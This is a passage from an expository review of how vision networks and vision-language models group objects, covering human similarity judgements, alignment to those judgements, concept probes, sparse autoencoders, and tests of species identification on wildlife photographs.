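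Mahner and colleagues also altered the colour, shape or background of objects in pictures, and the values of the network's dimensions mostly rose or fell as expected from their labels. They then generated new pictures to maximise a dimension's value, and these matched the labels too. Both tests made the dimensions look coherent, and only the comparison with people revealed the cages, because a dimension can respond both to the property in its label and to unrelated things.

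Across all pairs of objects, the similarities for people and VGG-16 were moderately correlated, at 0.55. Even when both chose the same odd one out, they often used different dimensions to do so. Agreement on an answer is therefore weak evidence that a network grouped the objects for the same reason people did.

### Dimensions that many networks share

A later study complicates the view that networks are mainly visual. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision models and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. Crowd workers then labelled 1,059 representative dimensions. The workers found no clear meaning in 78% of those that few models shared, compared with 4% of the most widely shared. They labelled 80% of the most widely shared dimensions as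 semantic or a mixture of semantic and visual.

Mahner and colleagues also divided each model's dimensions into a more shared half and a less shared half. The more shared half predicted which item people chose as the odd one out 42% of the time, and the less shared half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. Networks with different designs and training data thus develop some of the same groupings, and these tend to be ones that people recognise.

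However, the shared dimensions contributed no more to a model's similarities than the others did. A network can have a dimension for animals and still place a lizard near a fern, because many other dimensions also affect the placement. The study also measured how well dimensions grouped photographs of the same kind of object, such as 12 photographs of one kind of animal. The most shared dimensions did this well, but a dimension can keep pictures of one kind of animal together without placing that animal near its relatives.

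### Broad groups, single categories and boundaries

Whether a network places animals near their relatives depends on broader distinctions. To test these separately, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues collected judgements from 473 people for *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025). Their dataset, Levels, has three kinds of ImageNet picture triplets. A broad triplet shows pictures from three different categories, a fine-grained triplet shows three from one category, and a boundary triplet shows two from one category and one from another.

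Five people judged each triplet. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which each model chose the same picture as most of the five people. Guessing would score 33%. The last row gives the average agreement between one person and the majority of the others.

| Model | Training | Broad | Fine-grained | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 35.5 | 40.8 | 93.7 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 36.1 | 46.0 | 88.7 |
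| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 46.5 | 50.0 | 91.9 |
| CapPa | Producing captions | 43.0 | 49.4 | 70.4 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 46.9 | 53.4 | 82.0 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 57.4 | 57.7 | 89.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Images and text | 55.0 | 58.8 | 89.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images and text | 61.3 | 61.3 | 89.9 |
| People | | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

ViT-L agreed with people on boundary triplets more often than people agreed with each other, but on broad triplets it did little better than guessing. Training on labels had grouped pictures of the same category together without arranging the categories as people do. This is consistent with the cross-entropy loss, which treats every wrong label alike. It is evidence against the idea that ordinary training on labels reliably produces a human-like arrangement of broad groups.

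The broad triplets have no correct answer. People often disagreed on them and took longest to judge them, with a median of 3.25 seconds compared with 2.04 for boundary triplets. A low score means that a model's choices differ from the majority's, but some of the model's choices may be just as reasonable.

Gemini received the three pictures with a written question and answered in words, while the other models' scores came from dot products. Muttenthaler and colleagues call the two Gemini models especially weak on broad triplets, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's 61.3% is almost the same as the agreement among people.

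### The lizard near the plants

ViT-B placed pictures of lizards close to pictures of some plants and fruits. Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute this to similar texture, colour or background. The placement agrees with the feature account and conflicts with the taxonomy, which groups lizards with other animals. They didn't alter the pictures to test which feature was responsible, and the example is only an illustration. The near-chance score on broad triplets suggests that such misplacements were common in this network.

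Researchers then trained the network to imitate human similarity judgements, a process they call alignment. Afterwards, the network placed the lizards closer to other animals and further from plants and fruits.

The alignment began with a teacher, a large version of SigLIP. Its own weights stayed fixed, while a linear transformation of its features,

x′ = Wx + b

learned to match the same collection of 4.7 million human judgements. Doubling the leg values in the invented network is a simple transformation of this kind. A penalty discouraged large changes to W, so that pictures that were already close would mostly stay close. The teacher's agreement with people on this collection rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, near the estimated maximum of 66.7%.

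The transformed teacher then sorted ImageNet's training pictures into clusters. From these, the team drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher assigned a probability to each of the three possible pairs in every triplet. This artificial collection of judgements is called AligNet.

Finally, other networks, the students, learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Leaving out constants that scale the similarities, each student minimised

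L = average of Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair, q is the student's, and the sum covers the three pairs in a triplet. The second term keeps the student's weights θ close to their original values θ₀, and λ sets its strength.

Suppose the teacher gives 90% to the lizard and the dog and 5% to each of the other two pairs. Doubling the leg values in the invented network lowers the first term from 2.57 to 0.16, so training would favour this kind of change.

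After alignment, all the students scored between 66% and 69% on broad triplets, compared with 62% agreement among people. The models scored higher because a majority answer smooths out individual differences, so a model can match it more often than a typical person does. The scores don't show that the models judge similarity better than people. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025) reports an improvement of up to 93.5%. That figure is the relative gain for ViT-L, which had the lowest score before alignment and rose from 35.5% to 68.6%.

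Scores on fine-grained triplets rose for most students, to between 59% and 63%, and all the students reached 93% or 94% on boundary triplets.

In some networks, the broad groupings were already present in the features. A linear transformation that left the network's weights unchanged raised the smaller SigLIP's score on broad triplets from 46.9% to 68.2%, almost as much as full alignment did. Like the lizard's legs in the example, the relevant features had contributed too little to its similarity judgements. The same method raised ViT-L's score only from 35.5% to 41.8%. ViT-L may have lacked such features, or the penalty on large changes may have prevented the transformation from using them.

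Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that alignment generally moved pictures from the same broad WordNet group, such as animals or furniture, closer together relative to other distances, and moved pictures from different groups farther apart. As with soft labels, the designers had supplied this arrangement, so the unaligned networks better show what ordinary training produces.

### Effects on classification

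If the arrangement of categories affects how a network labels new things, aligning the network should change how well it classifies. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each network's features, using one labelled picture per category. Alignment improved accuracy in 32 of the 40 pairings of four networks with ten picture collections. It made DINOv2 2.7 times as accurate on breeds of cats and dogs.

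Most of the improvement did not depend on human judgements. In a control experiment, the students learned from the same teacher without the transformation that matched it to people. Their one-picture accuracy was only slightly lower, though consistently so across collections. Much of the benefit must have come from the teacher, which had learned from images with text, and from training on triplets.

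Alignment also improved every network on all four BREEDS tasks, which test whether a classifier extends a group such as "bear" to kinds of bear missing from its examples. These gains don't show how well a better arrangement of categories would help the networks place a kind of animal that was absent from AligNet's triplets, because BREEDS consists of ImageNet categories and the triplets came from ImageNet's whole training set. The aligned networks had probably been trained on unnamed images of polar bears and had learned the teacher model's judgements of how similar they are to brown bears.

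A network that started from random weights and learned only from AligNet supports this reading. It did about as well as the pretrained networks on Entity-13 and Entity-30, two of the BREEDS tasks. But with one labelled picture per category on ImageNet, it reached only about 27% accuracy, compared with 56% for SigLIP. It seems to have learned much more from the triplets about the broad groups tested in BREEDS than about the differences between individual categories.

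Accuracy on ImageNet-A, the collection of difficult photographs, rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Those photographs show categories seen in training, so the gain is in classifying unusual pictures of familiar things.

### From similarity to a label

The similarity between two images' features doesn't determine their labels, because the classifier weights the features separately for each label. Suppose the invented network has only two labels. "Fern" has weights of 1 for a green surface, 1 for a leafy background and −3 for legs, and "dog" has weights of 0, 0 and 2 for the same features. The network labels the fern and the dog correctly. The lizard's logit is 0 for "fern" and 2 for "dog", so the network labels it "dog", even though its features are more similar to the fern's. The lizards that lay near plants in ViT-B might also have received animal labels, but the example doesn't include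 their labels.

Similarity matters more directly when a system compares a new picture with one stored example of each category. Such a system would label the lizard "fern" with the original features and "dog" with the leg values doubled. Ordinary classifiers fall somewhere in between. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the nearest training picture in feature space usually predicted the label of an unseen object on CIFAR-10, but seldom on ImageNet.

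The human preference for semantic dimensions doesn't show that people recognise objects by meaning. The instructions for Levels told participants that they could judge by meaning or by appearance, and most of the objects were presumably familiar. A person who recognises a lizard can therefore answer from knowledge that the picture doesn't contain, whereas VGG-16's features come from training to label pictures. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people, too, may rely mainly on visual features to recognise objects.

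Human judgements do not follow a taxonomy either. The semantic dimensions in these studies include food, fire and softness as well as animals, and things related to fire may not be close in WordNet. A network that agrees with people could therefore group objects by use or setting.

A triplet of a dolphin, a shark and a hippopotamus would distinguish these possibilities better than the lizard example does. The shark is the odd one out by descent, but many people would probably choose the hippopotamus. A network trained on their choices would represent the dolphin as more similar to the shark and less similar to the hippopotamus, its closer relative.

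## Concept probes and the features found inside networks

A network may represent a dolphin as similar to a shark because of a fin, a grey surface or the surrounding water, and the similarity score alone doesn't show which. To find out, researchers look for concepts such as "striped" or "whale" in the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute from a picture.

Three questions about such a concept are easy to confuse: whether someone can read it from the activations, whether it affects the output, and whether it does so for categories that were missing from training. For example, in the invented network that called a leopard-print sofa a jaguar, one could read from the activations whether a picture contained legs, but legs never affected the label because they added the same amount to every logit.

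### Matching units with outlined concepts

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, tests what people can read from single units, the individual numbers in a layer. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, describes it as a measure of how well units match concepts such as objects, parts, textures and materials. People first outline the concepts in a collection of photographs. A program then marks the places where a unit k is most active and compares them with the outlines of a concept c:

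IoU(k, c) = (area in both) / (area in either)

The areas are totals over all the photographs. If a unit's active regions cover 300 pixels, stripes cover 500, and 200 pixels belong to both, the overlap is 200/600, or 0.33. The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest overlap, if that overlap is large enough.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* that the method struggles when several units share one concept or one unit responds to several. It also finds only concepts that someone has outlined, and the overlap between a unit's activations and the outlined regions doesn't depend on how the network uses the unit.

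### The concept "striped" and the label "zebra"

In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures how sensitive a classifier's output is to a concept the user chooses. To test "striped", the user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, then records one layer's activations for both. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them, pointing towards the striped side.

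The user then calculates how the zebra logit would change if the activations for a zebra picture x moved slightly in this direction. This is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇s_zebra(z)·v

where z is the list of activations for x, and the gradient ∇s_zebra(z) lists how fast the zebra logit rises with each of them. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

In a layer with only two activations, one for stripes and one for grass, v might be (0.8, 0.6) if many of the striped pictures also contained grass. If the gradient for one zebra picture is (2, −1), S is 2×0.8 − 1×0.6 = 1.0. If the gradient for another is (0.5, −1), S is −0.2. If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.9. A gradient of (0, 1) would also give a positive S of 0.6, although only the grass affects the logit in that picture.

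A high score can occur by chance. The gradients for pictures of one category often point in similar directions, so even a meaningless vector may give a positive S for nearly all the pictures. As a control, the user trains many vectors with random pictures in place of the striped ones and scores each vector. The user also retrains the "striped" vector several times against different random pictures. "Striped" counts as relevant to zebras only if its scores differ significantly from those of the random vectors.

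Stevens and colleagues object that TCAV shows correlation and can't establish that a concept drives the network's decisions. This criticism is fair for the vector, which may represent grass as well as stripes. The derivative does measure an effect on the output, but only that of a tiny change, so it doesn't predict whether removing the stripes altogether would change the label.

TCAV needs a logit for the category in question, so it can't give a zebra score for a network without a zebra label. A user could still calculate how "striped" affects the tiger and horse logits for pictures of zebras, which would help explain which of the two labels the network gives them.

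### Models that must go through concepts

A concept bottleneck model first estimates a set of named concepts, then computes the label from those estimates alone. Attribute-based naming has the same two stages, but it takes the link between attributes and categories from a description, while a bottleneck model learns it from labelled pictures.

Editing a concept means replacing its estimated value and recalculating the label. Suppose a model gives a zebra in deep shade 0.1 for stripes and 0.9 for hooves. The zebra label has weights of 4 for stripes and 1 for hooves, and the horse label has −1 and 2. The logits are 1.3 for zebra and 1.7 for horse, so the model predicts "horse". If a person who can see the stripes changes the stripes value to 1, the logits become 4.9 and 0.8, and the prediction changes to "zebra".

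In a concept bottleneck model, the concept values affect the label by design, but it is uncertain whether the value called "stripes" depends on stripes or on something that usually appears with them. Results from these models also don't carry over to ordinary classifiers, which have no concept stage. Restricting a model to concept values need not reduce its accuracy much. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2026) lists ImageNet accuracies of 68.0% to 79.5% for earlier bottleneck models built on CLIP, compared with 80.2% for a linear classifier that uses CLIP's features directly.

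### A liger and a tapir

Xiao, Ding and Liu (2022), in *Learnable Visual Words for Interpretable Image Recognition*, looked at which concepts a network finds in an animal it was not trained on. Their network describes each picture with "visual words", small patterns that different categories can share. A word's score is its best match anywhere in the picture, and the label depends only on these scores. Training repeatedly replaces each word with the most similar patch from a training picture, so people can see what the word stands for.

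Xiao and colleagues trained a network on 50 kinds of animal, with five words per kind, and then gave it a photograph of a liger, a cross between a lion and a tiger. The photograph activated words that came from a lion's face, a lion's hair and a tiger's stripes. The network could not name the liger because its output list contained only the 50 training categories. They don't report which of the 50 it chose.

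Ligers look like lions and tigers and are also closely related to them, so the result fits both the feature account and the taxonomy account. A photograph of an unseen tapir is more informative. Tapirs' closest living relatives are rhinoceroses and horses, but the network matched only the ear with a rhinoceros, and matched the body with a sheep and the face with an elephant. This favours the feature account, though Xiao and colleagues show just one picture of each animal and chose both as illustrations.

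They also compared categories in a small collection with ten labels. Birds and aeroplanes both strongly activated at least ten of the 50 words, while trucks and ships had almost none in common, even though both are vehicles. Wings or the sky in the background could explain the overlap between birds and aeroplanes.

### Sparse autoencoders

Visual words describe a network that learned them during its own training. A sparse autoencoder can analyse a network that is already finished. It is a second, smaller network that turns a list of activations z into a longer list of units u, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild z:

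u = ReLU(Ez + b)

ẑ = Du + c

Here E, D, b and c are learned weights and constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

L = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ u_i

so the autoencoder has to rebuild the activations accurately while keeping the total activity of its units low. The number λ sets the balance. Some versions, called TopK, instead keep only the K most active units and set the rest to zero.

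The list is longer because networks seem to store more concepts than they have activations, by giving each concept a direction instead of its own activation. Suppose a network has two activations, with stripes in the direction (1, 0), hooves in the direction (0, 1) and fur in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A furry picture with activations of (0.6, 0.8) could be described as 0.6 of stripes and 0.8 of hooves, with a total activity of 1.4, or as 1 of fur, with a total activity of 1. The penalty favours the second description because its total activity is lower.

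Training a sparse autoencoder to use few units at a time can also merge separate concepts. If stripes and hooves nearly always appeared together in the training pictures, one unit for both would mean fewer active units than one for each. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists this merging among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with the splitting of one concept into several units.

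People usually name a unit by looking at the pictures, or parts of pictures, that activate it most, but the unit may respond to something else, as with the visual and semantic dimensions of similarity. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, add that a vision transformer mixes information from the whole picture, so the patch where a unit is most active may not be what activates it. Their "roaring face" unit in CLIP needed eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth to activate.

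Units learned from one collection of pictures can match concepts in another. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained autoencoders on the activations that ImageNet pictures produced in DINOv3, a network that learned without labels. On almost all measures, the resulting units matched the concepts people had marked in a different collection, ADE20K, better than standard methods such as k-means clustering did.

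### Units that match branches of ImageNet's tree

If training produces features for whole branches of a taxonomy, some units should respond to every category in a branch and to nothing else. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such units in DINOv2. They used ImageNet pictures to train a separate autoencoder with 12,288 units on each of DINOv2's 40 layers. DINOv2 itself learned from unlabeled pictures, so its training did not include ImageNet's categories or taxonomy.

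For each unit, they listed the set C of ImageNet categories that activated it and found h, their lowest common ancestor. They then calculated

coverage = |C| / |L(h)|

height = average number of steps from the categories in C up to h

where L(h) is the set of all ImageNet categories under h. Suppose a unit responds to grey whales and killer whales, which are the only two categories under "whale", and that they are two and three steps below it. The coverage is 2/2 = 1 and the height is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5.

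If the unit also responds to one kind of shark, the lowest shared node moves up to "vertebrate". With 400 vertebrates on the list, the coverage falls to 3/400, or less than 0.01. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that one stray category can lower the coverage of an otherwise coherent unit too much. The problem is more serious when testing whether units group categories by visual features or by taxonomy. A unit for large grey sea animals would score almost the same as one that responds to unrelated things at random, so the method can't identify units that group lookalikes from different branches.

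At layer 36, Olson and colleagues found 90 units that responded to more than one category and had a coverage of exactly 1. These units responded to groups such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. At layer 24, units mostly responded either to a single category or to many dissimilar ones. The one exception they mention responded to seven kinds of bird and had a coverage of 0.119, which implies about 59 categories under the shared node. Olson and colleagues write in their discussion that early layers match the tree more strongly, but their results show that the match develops in late layers. The early-layer activations they studied contained almost no information about the picture.

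The 90 units are less than 1% of the layer's total, and small groups are easier to match by chance. Olson, Hinck and colleagues added controls for chance matches across all 40 layers in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025).

| | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 | Number examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2's own activations | 0 | 0 | 61,440 |
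| Random vectors | 6 | 6 | 491,520 |
| Autoencoder units | 479 | 593 | 491,520 |

Chance therefore can't explain most of the matches. The comparison with DINOv2's own activations is less informative, because these are probably seldom zero and would rarely pick out just a few categories. The 479 may also include units for a single category, which automatically have a coverage of 1.

Visual similarity could explain the groups more simply than taxonomy. Whales have smooth, dark bodies and appear against the sea, warships have grey hulls and guns, and woodwind instruments are thin tubes with keys. The setting could also separate whales from sharks, which have similar outlines, because photographers usually catch whales breaking the surface and sharks underwater. A whale unit that also responded to a whale skeleton in a museum would be harder to explain by visual similarity. Olson and colleagues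 did not alter the units to test their effects, but suggest doing so in future work.

### How deep the hierarchies go

Units that respond to small groups don't by themselves form a taxonomy, which has many levels. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether units form a tree. They compared six types of autoencoder on activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B, a model that handles both images and text. They built the trees from 500,000 pictures and evaluated them on another 500,000.

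In these trees, unit p is a parent of unit c if p is usually active whenever c is. Grandien and colleagues set seven requirements for the trees. Each unit should stand for an understandable concept, parents should be more general than their children, and the children of one parent should resemble each other. The other four concern activity in individual pictures. When a child is active, its parent should be active too, and the parent should usually be at least as active as the child. When a parent is active, a child of that parent should often be active, and their activity should increase together.

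The table gives averages over three training runs on CLIP for four of the six types.

| Autoencoder | Units in the tree | Parents | Greatest depth | Units at depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 3.67 | 80 |
| Nested numbers of units | 1,012 | 99 | 3.00 | 2 |
| Nested limits on active units | 3,341 | 1,372 | 5.67 | 1,147 |
| Tree imposed by design | 6,137 | 361 | 2.00 | 0 |

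Only the version with nested limits on active units produced more than a few units below the second level. Its top level was clearly more general than the next, but lower levels hardly differed in how specific they were. Imposing a tree made parent and child units activate together, but the groups had little meaning, and the children were often more general than their parents.

Absorption was a common fault in all the trees, and it results from the pressure to use few units. A picture of a penguin could activate both a "bird" unit and a "penguin" unit. But if the "penguin" unit also includes what birds have in common, one active unit is enough, so the "bird" unit may stay inactive. Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form, in which the parent becomes less active as the child becomes more so. Coverage can therefore underestimate what a network has learned, since a "bird" unit may miss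 penguins even if the network represents them much like other birds.

One tree placed angels under birds, probably because both have wings and feathers. Another placed swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under "pool". A pool of water and a billiard table look little alike and aren't close in a taxonomy, but they share a word, and CLIP learned from text. Most of the seven measures would not count either group as a mistake, because they judge similarity by the network's own activations. A branch whose categories only look alike can therefore score as well as one whose categories are related in a taxonomy.

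### Testing units against annotations and edited pictures

Klotz and colleagues compared units with human annotations instead. For birds, they used a collection with 312 annotated attributes, such as the colour and pattern of the belly. For everyday scenes, they used the names of the objects in each picture. They scored each match by

F1 = 2 × (pictures with both) / (pictures with the attribute + pictures that activate the unit)

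If 100 pictures show a striped belly, 80 activate the unit, and 60 do both, F1 is 120/180, or 0.67. One concept may split into several units, so an attribute could also be matched to up to three units together, which improved the matches.

A match could still be due to something that merely accompanies the attribute. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, for example a bird whose plain belly had become striped, or a street scene without its car. They checked the edits with a classifier and by eye. Their score is

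response = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average change in activity of the units matched to the added attribute, counting 1 for switching on and −1 for switching off, and Δ_rem is the same for the attribute removed. Suppose that in 100 pairs the "striped" units switch on 40 times and off 5 times, and the "plain" units switch off 30 times and on 10 times. The response is 0.35 − (−0.20) = 0.55.

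For untrained autoencoders the response was close to zero, as expected. Among trained ones, a better match did not always mean a better response. Klotz and colleagues varied the number of units from 128 to 4,096. With TopK autoencoders on birds, matches improved up to 2,048 units, but the response peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, most types of autoencoder with many units also matched the labels better but responded worse to actual changes. With more units, there are more chances that one will match a label by coincidence.

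This is a reason not to judge a "whale" unit only by how well it fits ImageNet's labels. Linear classifiers trained on the original activations identified the birds' attributes much better than the units did, so it would also be a mistake to assume a concept can't be read from a network just because no autoencoder unit matches it.

### Changing a unit and watching the output

Edited pictures can show what activates a unit, but not whether the unit affects the label. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) argues that even a perfect match between a unit and a known feature is only a correlation. An experimenter still has to change the unit and check that the intended output changes much more than the others.

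Stevens and colleagues do this by computing

z′ = z + D(u′ − u)

where u′ is the list of units after the change. The rest of the network then continues from z′. The formula changes only what the chosen unit contributes and keeps everything that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. They report that changing units for bird markings altered the predicted species in the expected way. In a network that labels every part of a scene, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" without affecting the other parts.

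They also found units in CLIP that respond to things that look little alike. One responded to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes, and another to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach. The closest "Brazil" unit they found in DINOv2 responded most strongly to lamps. Training with text may therefore produce groupings that shared visible features can't easily explain, though these examples are hand-picked. The groupings follow culture and events more than any taxonomy.

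Sharma changed units in a classifier that sorted aircraft into 70 families and was right on 92.2% of test pictures. For each of eight hand-picked units, the experiment used the 50 picture patches that activated it most. Sharma either blurred the area around the patch or set the unit to zero throughout the picture.

| Change | Fall in the correct label's logit | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the area around the unit's patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
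| Blur a random area of the same picture | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Set the unit to zero | 0.098 | 0% |
| Set a random unit to zero | 0.000 | 0% |

The units marked image areas that affected the label, but no single unit determined it. Blurring an area removes all the information the network could get from it, whereas other units can compensate when one is set to zero. A small effect from zeroing one unit therefore doesn't rule out that the network uses the concept. The random units are a weak control because most units are inactive in any given picture, so setting them to zero changes nothing.

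Two of Sharma's units clearly responded to several families of aircraft, which makes them the most relevant to unseen categories. One responded mainly to the fairings under the wings, and the most common family made up only 36% of its strongest patches. Blurring around those patches changed 54% of the labels, more than for any other unit. But setting the unit to zero lowered the correct logit by 0.012, less than for any other unit. The logit fell most, by 0.237, when a unit that responded only to the Boeing 747 was set to zero. Units that respond to a single family may influence the label more than shared units do, but eight units are too few to establish this.

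Benou and Riklin Raviv found larger effects with parts that several categories share. They trained one autoencoder on CLIP's features for small patches and another on its features for whole pictures, then learned weights linking the two sets of units. For example, units for a head and a wing can contribute to a unit for "bird". A concept bottleneck model then computes the label from the whole-picture units. When the researchers suppressed the "snake body" unit in the area of the snake's body, the probability of the predicted label fell by 16.7 percentage points on average. Suppressing it elsewhere in the picture had much less effect, and suppressing random units had almost none.

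"Snake body" isn't typical, because it was among the three parts with the strongest effects. The change also reached the label through the new table and classifier, which the researchers had trained for the purpose. The experiment shows that a model can depend on a shared part when its designers build that route, but it doesn't show how much CLIP itself depends on shared parts.

### Applying units to new collections

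In all these interventions, the network had already learned the categories. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tested something closer to unseen categories by training an autoencoder on some collections of pictures and using it on others. Their method strengthens every unit that is active for a picture by the same factor before CLIP chooses a label. The autoencoder in the middle column was trained on small everyday pictures and birds. For the last column, they trained a separate autoencoder on unlabelled pictures from each collection.

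| Collection | CLIP alone | Autoencoder from other collections | Autoencoder from the same collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 24.9% | 18.6% | 27.7% |
| Food | 80.7% | 81.1% | 81.2% |
| Flowers | 63.7% | 64.1% | 64.8% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.5% | 79.7% | 81.0% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.8% | 45.8% | 54.8% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.6% | 30.8% | 34.7% |

Units from other collections raised accuracy on three of the six collections and lowered it on the other three. Accuracy fell where the autoencoder reconstructed the new activations poorly, so its units did not describe the new pictures well. Turning the method off for pictures whose activations were poorly reconstructed brought accuracy back to about CLIP's own level.

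The gains say less about individual concepts than they seem to. Chatzoudis and colleagues prove that strengthening all the active units is equivalent to

z′ = z + α(z − m) + α(ẑ − z)

followed by rescaling, where m is close to the average activation in the autoencoder's training pictures and α sets the strength. With perfect rebuilding, the last term is zero, and the method simply exaggerates how a picture differs from the average. That requires no units for stripes or wings.

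Choosing which units to strengthen made a much larger difference. Selecting them with the help of correct labels for similar pictures raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.0% to 85.4%. A version that used the same labels without an autoencoder reached 84.1%, so most of the gain came from the labels. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the units most useful for rebuilding activations are not necessarily the most useful for choosing a label.

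The six collections were new to the autoencoder but, as in other zero-shot tests, probably not to CLIP. The experiment therefore tests whether units identified using some pictures also describe others. It does not show whether the same units would determine the label of an animal that was new to CLIP.

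## Species identification by general-purpose models

Wildlife photographs make a useful field test because biological taxonomy groups animals by descent rather than appearance, and unrelated species can look alike. Most species are also rare in photo collections, so a model may have learned from few or no labelled pictures of them. People now send wildlife photographs to general-purpose vision-language models such as ChatGPT, which can answer with any name they have learned.

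### An opossum in Colombia

In May 2026, camera traps in the Morrocoy reserves in northern Colombia photographed a small mammal on the ground. Paez Salamanca (2026) reports in *Is conservation AI ready?* that ChatGPT suggested *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, the cacomistle, a long-tailed relative of the raccoon. An expert, Juan Fernando Díaz Nieto, identified the animal as *Metachirus myosuros*, an opossum.

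Opossums are marsupials and cacomistles belong to the order Carnivora, so the lowest main rank they share is class (Mammalia), four ranks above species. Colombia has many other opossums, and any of them would have been a closer relative. The answer was also geographically implausible, because the cacomistle's known range ends in Panama and the prompt had specified Colombia. Kyoseva (2026) puts this point first in the publisher's account of the case, *New study maps where AI species identification fails*.

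Paez Salamanca concludes that the model gave more weight to visual resemblance than to geography. That is plausible, since cacomistles and this opossum both have a pointed face and a long tail. But the prompt also described the animal as walking on its toes, with a triangular face, a long horizontal tail and possibly bands. Cacomistles have banded tails and this opossum doesn't, so the description may have suggested the wrong animal. Repeating the query with the photograph alone would have helped to separate the two explanations. The case shows that a general-purpose model can mistake an animal for a distant relative rather than a close one, but not how often this happens or whether the photograph caused the error.

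ChatGPT made a different kind of error in a second record from the same fieldwork. It gave the porcupine *Coendou vossi* an outdated name, because zoologists had recognised the animal as a separate species only in 2025. The model may have processed the animal's visible features correctly, even though its answer was wrong under the current taxonomy.

### Ten thousand photographs

Paez Salamanca then gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, 10,000 photographs from iNaturalist. The photographs showed 1,690 vertebrate species that occur in Colombia, with 2,000 photographs each of amphibians, birds, fishes, mammals and reptiles. Paez Salamanca told the model only that the animal had been seen in Colombia, and required it to name a family, genus and species for every photograph.

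The model named the right species in 9.5% of the pictures. Accuracy was 18.9% for reptiles, 17.2% for mammals, 4.5% for birds, 4.0% for fishes and 2.6% for amphibians. A typical user would see higher accuracy, because the sampling gave every genus in an order the same chance of selection, even if people rarely photograph it.

Katie Murray, an ecologist quoted in the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think*, warns that a wildlife model can work badly and still seem very confident. GPT-5.2 was less confident than that, rating its confidence as high for only 1.5% of the pictures and medium for 84%, but even "medium" was generous for answers that were mostly wrong.

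The wrong answers varied greatly in their taxonomic distance from the correct species. In the median mammal family, 31.2% of the wrong species names still belonged to the correct family. For fishes this figure was 1.8%, and in the median fish family 18.8% of the wrong answers were not fishes. Paez Salamanca measured taxonomic distance but not resemblance, so a fish called a reptile might have looked like one, or the picture might have been unclear. The only mammals in the sample were primates, rodents and carnivores. It included no marsupials, so we can't use it to estimate how common the opossum error is.

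Species with more public photographs on iNaturalist were generally easier for the model, and recently described species were harder. Tests with Claude and Gemini gave similar patterns. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. The fitted curve puts accuracy for mammals at 41% near the low end of the range of photograph counts, which is hard to reconcile with a rising curve and an overall accuracy of 17.2%. (The curves give more weight to answers with higher stated confidence, which may explain part of the gap.)

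The photograph counts are a proxy for the number of pictures of each species in the model's training data, which outsiders can't observe. A species with 20 public photographs is probably rare in that data but not necessarily absent, so "unseen" in tests of commercial models often means only "rare".

### Accuracy from phylum to species

Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, tested 18 open-weight models on a benchmark called Bio-VQA. It includes 100,000 pictures of 3,403 species, 10,000 from each of ten groups of organisms. For each picture, the models had to name the organism's group at every taxonomic rank from phylum down, without a list of options.

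Half of the pictures show chordates, the phylum that contains all vertebrates. A program that answered "Chordata" every time, without looking at the picture, would therefore score 0.500 at phylum. Three of the 18 models scored less than that. To allow for such easy points, Rayeed and colleagues calculate

lift = (S − φ) / (1 − φ)

where S is a model's score and φ is the score from always giving the most common answer. The table applies this formula to the averages at each rank. The last column is for BioCLIP 2, a specialist model that matches pictures with names as CLIP does, but learned from pictures of organisms and their taxonomic labels.

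| Rank | Most common answer | Average of 18 models | Lift | BioCLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 0.500 | 0.725 | 0.45 | 0.925 |
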